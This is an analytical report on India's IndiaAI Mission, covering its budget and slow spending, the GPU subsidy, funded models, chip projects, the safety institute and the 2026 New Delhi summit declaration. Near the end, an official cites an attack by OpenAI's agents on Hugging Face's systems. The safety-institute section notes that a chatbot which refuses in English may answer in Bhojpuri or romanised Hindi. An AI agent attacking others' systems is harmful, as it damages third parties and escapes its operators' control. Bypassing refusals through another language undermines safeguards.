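The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, to run for five years. PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* describes its seven parts, and a ministry answer, Rajya Sabha's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), gives the money for each:

| Part | What it pays for | Crore rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | At least 10,000 GPUs for startups and researchers | 4,563 |
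| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971 |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI startups | 1,943 |
| FutureSkills | University courses, fellowships, teaching labs in smaller cities | 883 |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689 |
| Datasets Platform | Access to non-personal data | 200 |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible AI | 20 |
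| Overheads and contingency | | 103 |

Computing takes 44% of the total. Safety work gets 0.2%, a fifth of the allowance for overheads.

The five-year figure is a ceiling, and the ministry has to obtain the money year by year. It gave these figures to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology (in crore rupees, for financial years that start in April):

| Year | Requested | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
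|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 257 (to 31 December) |
| 2026–27 | 2,000 | 1,000 | | |

By the end of 2025, after 22 of its 60 months, the mission had spent 276 crore, less than 3% of its outlay. *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, describes more than 1,100 crore of computing subsidy as "disbursed". That is four times the mission's total spending at the end of 2025, so it presumably includes subsidies that the government had approved but not yet paid. Some commentators also mistake the mission's revised budget of 800 crore for spending.

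MeitY attributed the halving of the 2026–27 budget to low spending in the first half of the previous year, Business Standard (2026) reported, while officials quoted in Telecomlive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* called it part of a deliberate strategy. The parliamentary committee was concerned that the ministry had "not been able to convince the Ministry of Finance", according to ThePrint. MeitY's explanation fits the figures best, since the finance ministry had little reason to give 2,000 crore to a programme that had spent 19 crore out of 552 crore.

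### How the computing scheme works

Private cloud companies own most of the GPUs the government advertises, and they bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bid sets the rate, and companies that want to join the scheme offer their chips at that rate. MeitY then lists the chips on a portal, where startups, researchers, students and public bodies apply to use them. The government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users, as it told the Rajya Sabha (2025).

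The 65 rupees an hour that ministers usually quote is an average over all the chips in the scheme, many of them much weaker than the H100, an Nvidia chip that developers widely use for training. The lowest bid for the H100 was 153 rupees an hour on demand, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reports that users pay about 92 rupees for it.

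A university group that adapts a speech model on eight H100s for ten days uses 1,920 GPU-hours. This costs about 294,000 rupees, of which the group pays 177,000. A funded laboratory can afford that, and the scheme probably does the most good for projects of this size.

Training a large model from scratch costs far more. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 17.9 million GPU-hours. At 92 rupees an hour, that would cost 165 crore rupees. Sarvam's bill was somewhat lower, at 148 crore after a subsidy reduced it from 247 crore, according to veda.ng, a personal website that draws on parliamentary answers and press reports. The rate before the subsidy works out at 138 rupees an hour. Sarvam probably got a lower rate because long rentals cost less than hourly ones.

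### Idle chips and the five-year guarantee

The number of GPUs in the scheme grew from 14,517 in early 2025 to more than 38,000 by that December, and in February 2026 the government announced another 20,000. These figures count GPUs that companies have undertaken to provide, whether or not they have installed them. By June 2025 the government had approved 34,333 GPUs and companies had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. A later letter from the mission to its providers, which veda.ng cites from The Economic Times, listed 33,099 GPUs as committed, 12,638 as assigned to users and 7,418 as in use, which is fewer than one in four of those committed.

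Parliamentary figures support this too. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 GPUs running continuously would supply that in ten days. The total probably excludes foundation-model developers, since Sarvam's reported allotment alone is nearly twice as large. With Sarvam's allotment added, the GPUs would need a month to supply the hours.

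Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." Two weeks later, the same newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI developers were struggling to secure chips, memory and power. Both reports can be true. Takshashila had warned in 2025 that the eligibility rules would leave capacity unused. A startup may also need a thousand linked chips of the newest type, which a few hundred older ones scattered among fifteen providers cannot replace.

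The ministry responded in October 2026 by guaranteeing demand. In a new round for 10,000 GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. It also intends to encourage providers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. There is a reasonable case for the guarantee, because a company that borrows to buy expensive chips needs to know that someone will rent them, and Indian demand is still uncertain.

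But the guarantee could be very expensive. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours. At 115 rupees an hour, the average lowest bid in the earlier rounds, they would cost about 5,040 crore rupees, more than the mission's whole allocation for computing. Users' payments would recover part of that, but only for the hours they use. The guarantee moves the risk of idle chips from the providers to the taxpayer, and it would run well past the mission's planned end in 2029. With so many of the present GPUs idle, MeitY would do better to find out first why users are not coming.

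### Which models the money has produced

The mission had received 506 proposals for Indian foundation models by the end of April 2025. It chose Sarvam that month and three more companies in May. By August 2026 it was backing 20 proposals. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle images or speech as well as text, and eight are for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property.

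The first four plans compare as follows with the releases that ANI lists from the government's August reply. Parameters are the numerical values a model learns in training, and their number is a rough measure of the model's size.

| Developer | Announced plan | Releases the government named |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | 120 billion parameters, open source, for public services | Models of 30 and 105 billion parameters, and Indus |
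| Soket AI | 120 billion parameters, open source, for defence, health and education | |
| Gnani AI | 14 billion parameters, for real-time speech | A speech-to-speech model |
| Gan AI | 70 billion parameters, for turning text into speech | |
| BharatGen, led by IIT Bombay | | Multilingual models |
| Avataar AI | | A video generation model |

Sarvam has built a model close to the size it promised. The government reportedly supported it through debentures that must convert into shares and could give the government a 1–2% stake, so the public will get something back if Sarvam succeeds, which it would not from an ordinary grant. More than 85% of the computing subsidy counted by Takshashila went to Indian model developers, so the scheme has so far served a few companies much more than the wider group of researchers it was meant for.

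A model's size does not show its quality, and the Takshashila Institution considers that the most advanced reasoning still comes from American and Chinese laboratories. It describes the Indian models as mainly a way for citizens to reach services in their own language, by text or speech, so they should be judged on how well they do that. If a farmer in Bihar describes a crop disease in Bhojpuri over a bad phone line, an Indian model needs to understand him better than a free, open foreign model would. If it doesn't, the subsidy has bought India some useful engineering experience but not a better product.

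### Data as the neglected input

The mission's data platform, AIKosh, had 367 datasets in May 2025. By February 2026 it had 7,541 datasets and 273 models. It had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads by December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. That is only three or four downloads per dataset, which suggests the collection has grown faster than demand for it.

In July 2026 Vaishnaw welcomed an industry proposal for "data trusts", bodies that would hold a sector's datasets and set the terms of their use. Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026) reports that he suggested a pilot at the Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad. A health trust, for instance, might hold chest scans from many hospitals on secure servers and let a startup train a diagnostic tool on them under fixed conditions. AIKosh was designed for non-personal data, so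 a trust would be most useful for records too sensitive to publish. The pilot was only under consideration, and it would have to comply with the DPDP Act wherever the records identified patients.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the mission should spend any additional money on data. He says computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, while some Indian languages are losing their last fluent speakers, who can't be recorded later. He would pay for fieldwork and for digitising court records and radio archives. The mission allots computing 23 times as much as data, so moving even a small share would greatly increase the data budget. His premise about falling prices looks weaker after the shortages of October 2026, but the argument about languages doesn't depend on it, because GPUs will still be available to rent in some form in 2030.

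### Can India make its own AI chips?

The government depends on foreign chips. In March 2026, the ministry said that GPUs "are primarily manufactured in one country", according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. The government approved the India Semiconductor Mission in 2021 to reduce this dependence over time. The mission pays half the cost of approved factories and supports companies that design chips.

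By December 2025 the government had approved ten chip projects, one of them a foundry, which makes chips from silicon wafers. The other nine package and test chips (Menon, *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, PRS Legislative Research, 2026). Packaging means cutting up finished wafers, connecting each chip to its contacts and sealing it in a case. Micron's plant at Sanand in Gujarat, for example, assembles and tests memory chips. By August 2026 the government had approved twelve projects with a combined investment of 1.64 lakh crore rupees (1.64 trillion), and three had begun commercial production.

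None of the twelve can make chips like the H100. Tata Electronics is building the foundry at Dholera, also in Gujarat, with the Taiwanese company Powerchip. It will make chips of 28 nanometres and larger, which are used in cars, appliances and power equipment. TSMC, also Taiwanese, makes the H100 on a 4-nanometre-class process, several generations ahead. The two newest projects together added only about 4,000 crore rupees to the planned investment, less than half a billion dollars, while Menon puts the cost of a modern chip factory at ten billion dollars.

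The chip programme has also spent slowly, using 23% of its budget in 2023–24 and 9% in 2024–25. This delay is easier to defend than the AI mission's, because the ministry pays the subsidy only when a company meets its targets, so the money goes unspent if a factory is late. The parliamentary committee still criticised the delay between approval and payment, according to *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays in MeitY's AI and semiconductor push*.

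A second phase, with 1,000 crore for 2026–27, is to support chip-making equipment, materials and Indian chip designs. Vaishnaw opened its application portal on 6 November 2026 and said that the plan for an Indian GPU was being finalised, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. Aryan reports that a month earlier the government had been looking at Indian GPUs particularly for inference, which means running models that have already been trained. Inference is a sensible place to start because an inference chip can do useful work alone or in small groups, whereas training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for months.

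Designing a chip is also much cheaper than building a factory for it, and the mission was already supporting 23 design companies at the end of 2025. But an Indian GPU competitive with Nvidia's would need a foreign factory, most likely in Taiwan. If India made it at Dholera, it would be slower and use more electricity for the same work. The project could give India bargaining power and expertise, but it would not provide an independent supply for years.

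### The "application capital" of the world

Shares in AI companies were falling worldwide on the day Vaishnaw opened the portal, and a reporter asked him whether this was an opportunity for India. He replied that the industry was going through a "very tumultuous" period and that India would concentrate on using AI across its economy, according to Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026). He aims to make India "the application capital of the world", especially in farming, health care and education.

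The economic case for this is strong. India can benefit from the race between the largest laboratories without paying for it, just as it built a software industry on processors designed elsewhere. A tool that reads a lab report aloud in Odia needs good speech and translation, and a modest model can provide both at a price a district hospital can afford. If model prices fall, a country that mainly uses models will gain, though one that has borrowed heavily to build them may not. The approach also spreads the benefits more widely, and Vaishnaw has often described this as the mission's purpose: "Technology should not be left in the hands of a few."

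The best argument for building models at home comes from Vaishnaw's own secretary, Krishnan, who warned in October 2026 that proprietary models could carry Indian data abroad and learn from it. He said India was developing its own capability to preserve strategic autonomy, according to webindia123's *PM has given guidance to democratise technology* (2026). A hospital whose diagnostic tool runs on an American company's model also depends on that company's prices and on American export policy. Open models solve part of this problem because the hospital can run a downloaded copy on an Indian server, so its data stays there and nobody can withdraw the model. But the next, better model may not be open. Indian models are therefore partly a form of insurance, and for that purpose India needs people who can train a competent large model more than it needs the best model in the world.

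The sums are clearly too small to put India at the frontier. The mission's five-year budget is about a tenth of Menon's figure for the price of one modern chip factory. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026) notes that the government announced no large investment in frontier models in its 2026–27 budget. The government relied more on private money, offering a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign cloud companies that use Indian data centres. Takshashila expects these measures to do much more for data centres than the mission's subsidies. The tax measures may bring a lot of computing to India, but private companies will own it and can choose their customers.

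A lack of money has not been the main obstacle to the application strategy so far, since the mission has not managed to spend what it had. Its results after more than two years are also modest for a country that wants to lead the world in applications. By August 2026 its hackathons and challenges had produced 62 prototypes, and public institutions were using 20 AI tools that came out of them, though private companies have surely deployed many more without the mission's help. Subsidised GPUs do little for a startup that has a working crop-disease tool but no buyer. In October Vaishnaw's ministry proposed to approve a list of companies that could bid for AI projects in central and state departments, Aryan reports. If departments then buy from these companies, that could do more for his aim than the next 10,000 GPUs.

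## The Safety Institute and the 2026 summit

Vaishnaw announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, under the safety component of the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about 20 crore rupees. In October 2026 a mission official said the institute had yet to be formally constituted. Vaishnaw's ministry hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Britain started the summits in 2023 to discuss severe risks, but the declaration that countries endorsed in New Delhi does not contain the word "risk".

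### How the institute is meant to work

Six weeks before the announcement, the opposition member Derek O'Brien asked in the Rajya Sabha whether the institute would be an adviser and not a regulator, and how the government would choose its members. Prasada's written reply, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), described India's AI rankings and the mission's progress. It mentioned a consultation on the institute's scope and operating model but answered neither question.

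Vaishnaw announced the institute together with 18,000 subsidised GPUs and the call for Indian foundation models. *India Takes the Lead* (IndiaAI, 2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which the mission runs the hub and universities, research bodies and companies join by taking on projects. These participants are to use Indian datasets and study problems specific to Indian society and languages. The Press Information Bureau (2025) presented the institute as part of the techno-legal approach and said its purpose was to help researchers and developers build AI safety tools.

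To choose projects, the mission publishes a list of themes, invites proposals from Indian institutions and companies, and funds the ones it selects. It had picked eight by December 2024, before the institute had been announced:

| Subject | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| Making a generative model "unlearn" particular data | IIT Jodhpur |
| Synthetic data and other methods to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee |
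| Reducing bias in health care systems | National Institute of Technology, Raipur |
| Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune and Mindgraph Technology |
| Machine learning that protects privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
| Tools for assessing a model's fairness | IIIT Delhi and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
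| ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms | Civic Data Labs |
| Track-LLM, a framework for testing large language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre |

A second call asked for deepfake detectors, watermarking and labelling, stress-testing tools, risk assessment and ethical frameworks. The total has since reached thirteen.

Some of this research could fill gaps in Indian law. The DPDP Act, for example, does not address models already trained on data that a company has to erase. Retraining a large model to remove one person's records would be far too expensive. Unlearning methods are meant to adjust the finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on those records. If IIT Jodhpur can make that work reliably, the government could reasonably require it.

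### Does India have a safety institute?

Official statements conflict on whether the institute has been set up. A written reply to Parliament before the summit said that India "has established" it, according to The Morung Express' *India to host AI impact summit 2026*. In March 2026 New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already at work. But in October Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer and a joint secretary in MeitY, said the mission would add to its thirteen projects once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A week earlier, Hindustan Times had run an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

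So far, the institute has most likely been only a name for a set of research grants, with no organization that could hire testers or sign an agreement with a model developer. The 2025 announcement named no director and gave no staff numbers or separate budget. India was also not among the ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes, which first met in November 2024.

The output also looks limited. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said in October that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". A safety benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing how safely models behave, and it costs far less to make than a model. Vatsa's criticism is harder to dismiss because IIT Jodhpur has one of the first eight projects.

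### Is a network enough?

There is a sensible case for the design. India already has capable computer scientists in public institutions, and small grants can direct their work towards safety without the cost of a new laboratory. These scientists are also better placed than foreign testers to find some of the harms that matter in India. A British or American institute is unlikely to check whether a hiring tool treats surnames as a sign of caste. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Bhojpuri, or in Hindi typed in Latin letters, and testers need to know the language to find this out.

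However, low cost is an advantage only up to a point. Divided equally among thirteen projects, the five-year allocation comes to about 1.6 crore rupees each, or roughly $170,000, which pays for a few researchers and some computing. India's design is not unusual, since Canada's institute also works through partners and sits inside a ministry. But Canada launched its institute with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. That is more than ten times India's allocation for safety.

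The lack of legal power worries me less than the lack of capacity. Britain's institute has tested leading models by agreement with their developers, without legal power to compel them. India could seek similar agreements and has some leverage, since Anthropic said in February 2026 that India had become its second-largest market. But to find out whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, a tester also needs security specialists who know how such attacks work, software that lets the model act as an agent, and enough computing power to run many attempts. It needs secure premises too if the developer is to share an unreleased model. None of the first eight projects sets out to build this capacity.

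Independence is a harder problem. The mission that hosts the institute allots almost a hundred times as much to Indian foundation models as to safety, and the government may end up with a small stake in Sarvam. An institute inside the mission would have to publish any bad results about models the mission had paid for. Canada's example shows that a ministry can house such a body, but it does not remove this conflict. A separate budget and a right to publish without the ministry's approval would help.

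MeitY has not really answered these objections. Its 2024 reply avoided the question of what powers the institute would have, and Shrivastava's promise of more projects does not settle who would test a leading model.

### Vaishnaw's ministry as host

The India AI Impact Summit took place at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, a day longer than planned. MeitY organised it through the IndiaAI Mission. More than twenty heads of state or government and the chief executives of the leading AI companies attended, and Vaishnaw said there were over 500,000 visitors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit*. Prime Minister Modi opened the leaders' meetings. Vaishnaw spoke for the government on most of the results, including the investment total and the progress of the declaration.

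The earlier summits had moved away from their original focus on the dangers of advanced AI. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including India, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. At Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, including thresholds beyond which they would not develop or release a model. The Paris summit of 2025, which India co-chaired, paid much more attention to investment and public benefit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement.

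The New Delhi summit continued the move away from safety, which Vaishnaw had not started but showed no clear wish to reverse. It was the first summit of the series in the Global South, and its organisers arranged the programme around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or themes, one of which was safe and trusted AI. According to Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers*, Vaishnaw told reporters that, beyond regulation, broad consensus was needed on using AI for social good.

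The summit was poorly organised in places. Traffic around the venue came to a standstill, and the police closed the exhibition to the public on 19 February for Modi's visit, although people had registered for that day. A security lockdown left some delegates without food or water. A Bengaluru entrepreneur reported that his company's devices had been stolen from its stand, and the Delhi police later recovered them. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* recounts that Bill Gates withdrew from the programme although he was in India at the time.

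In the summit's best-known embarrassment, Galgotias University presented a robot dog as its own development, and social media users recognised it as a Unitree Go2, a commercially available Chinese robot. Vaishnaw had shared a video of it that later disappeared from his account. The organisers told the university to leave, and it apologised. The incident was awkward for a government that wanted to show what India could build itself, though it reveals little about the summit's policy.

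### What the declaration commits its signatories to

The summit's main document is a declaration of about two pages. On 20 February Vaishnaw said that 70 countries had signed and that talks with others were continuing, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit draws $250 billion in infrastructure pledges* (2026). The text came out late the next day, and the government counted 88 endorsers. The AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 89: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. By March the ministry counted 92, presumably because more had joined.

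The breadth of that list is a diplomatic achievement. It includes China, Russia, Iran and Israel, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. Nigeria and South Africa are not among the 89, a notable gap for a summit intended to represent the Global South.

Countries could agree so widely because the text asks almost nothing of them. It has a section on each of the seven themes, and each section ends by recognising or taking "note of" one or more initiatives. Those initiatives include:

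- a charter on wider access to AI resources
- a collection of AI applications that other countries can copy
- the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice
- a network of scientific institutions
- principles for retraining workers

The declaration describes all of these as voluntary and several as "non-binding". It sets no deadlines, allocates no money and creates no body to check progress. A government that endorsed the text and did nothing would break no promise in it, except perhaps a general one to work towards "shared understanding".

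The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), a draft that European delegations received on 10 February, matches the final declaration almost word for word. The content was therefore essentially settled six days before the summit opened, and by 20 February Vaishnaw was negotiating only the number of signatures.

Separately, thirteen Indian and foreign developers joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations*. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that current tests neglect (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The language commitment is useful and suits India well. If a developer claims that its model is safe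 in Tamil, somebody outside the company should check, and a working IndiaAI Safety Institute would be the obvious choice. But neither commitment covers what a company should do if its model is dangerous, which was the main subject of the Seoul promises.

### Investment pledges and signed deals

Vaishnaw said that investment commitments had passed $250 billion, and he separately expected more than $200 billion to flow into Indian AI over two years, according to the Press Information Bureau. Most of the announced money came from two Indian companies:

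| Announcement | Size | Status in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries: AI and data infrastructure | $110 billion over seven years | Company plan |
| Adani Group: data centres run on renewable power | $100 billion by 2035 | Company plan |
| Microsoft: AI across the Global South | $50 billion by 2030 | Company plan, only partly for India |
| Blackstone and partners: Neysa, an Indian AI cloud company | $600 million | Equity investment |
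| Tata Group and OpenAI | No total given | Signed partnership, with OpenAI as first customer of a Tata data centre business |
| AMD and Tata Consultancy Services | Up to 200 megawatts of capacity | Expanded partnership |

The two-year forecast does not fit these timetables. If Reliance and Adani spread their spending evenly, they would invest around $50 billion between them in the first two years, a quarter of what Vaishnaw expected. They might spend faster at the start, but data centres need land, power connections and chips that are in short supply. The remaining $150 billion would have to come from companies whose announcements at the summit were much smaller or not specific to India.

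Signed deals make up a small part of the total. Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* distinguishes the plan Reliance announced from the partnership Tata and OpenAI had signed. The Reliance plan still has some value, since the company built a national mobile network within a few years and has the means to build data centres. But Reliance can delay or shrink the plan without breaking a contract, and the Indian government would have no claim against it.

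Prasada gave Parliament an account of the results in March, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. He repeated the figure of more than $250 billion but described it as commitments that companies had announced, and he did not say how much they had already invested. He also said the government had not designed the summit to estimate growth or jobs. The summit had cost 65 crore rupees by 9 March, which is modest for an event of this size but more than three times what the mission has set aside for safety over five years.

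The clearest follow-up has been inside the government. The Cabinet Secretariat asked ministries where AI could help them, and 62 ministries and departments sent in 762 problems, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. The secretariat passed the list to MeitY. This could create the government demand that Indian AI startups have lacked, though listing problems does not commit ministries to buying anything. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, during summit week.

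### The dispute over the agenda

The summit's defenders argue that most countries have more to gain from access to AI than from another discussion of its worst dangers. A country without enough data centres, trained engineers or models in its own languages cannot use the technology well and will have little influence over the rules. Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's junior foreign minister, said at the United Nations in July 2026 that the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take a meaningful part in AI governance, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

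Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on severe AI risks, told Nolan that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these subjects were missing from the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about such risks, called it a good sign that companies had made any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

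The declaration's text supports Brakel, because it contains neither "safety" nor "risk". The organisers' theme of safe and trusted AI became "Secure and Trusted AI", and that section recommends "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. It says that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important but does not name any. Singh claimed in July that the summit had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse, but the declaration mentions none of them.

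The declaration also does little to widen access to AI. Vaishnaw told reporters that the idea of democratising AI resources "has been accepted by all" (The Week, *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026), but the endorsers agreed only that affordable access is important. Poor countries seeking GPUs got a voluntary charter, and no country promised another any computing power, data or money. The declaration does not mention that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing, as Nolan points out.

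Vaishnaw's best defence is probably that a stronger text would have had fewer signatures. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his summit speech and urged countries to build on American technology. The United States was very unlikely to endorse binding duties a year after refusing to sign the Paris statement. That explains why the declaration is voluntary, but not why a voluntary text could not mention risk, since the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley declaration, which did. American policy had changed since 2023, so a stronger sentence on risk might have lost the declaration a signature, but the draft of 10 February already lacked such a sentence.

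Later events have weakened the argument that the hazards were theoretical. In September 2026, as calls for a pause in AI development spread, sources in Vaishnaw's ministry said India would not slow down because it was building applications, not frontier models. They also acknowledged safety risks and said the government was tightening its rules on reporting incidents, according to Rediff's *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls* (2026). The distinction between applications and frontier models is fair for development, since a crop-advice tool does not need the same controls as a model that can break into computer systems, but Indian banks and hospitals could still be attacked with frontier models built elsewhere.

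Shrivastava took a different tone in October. He cited Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as reasons for "proper regulation and guardrails", Business Standard reported. He also objected that the United States and China were discussing AI safety between themselves. The two governments had agreed in late September to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents, and planned further talks for November. India has a strong claim to take part because of its large population and number of AI users. It could press that claim more easily if it had a functioning institute with test results to share.
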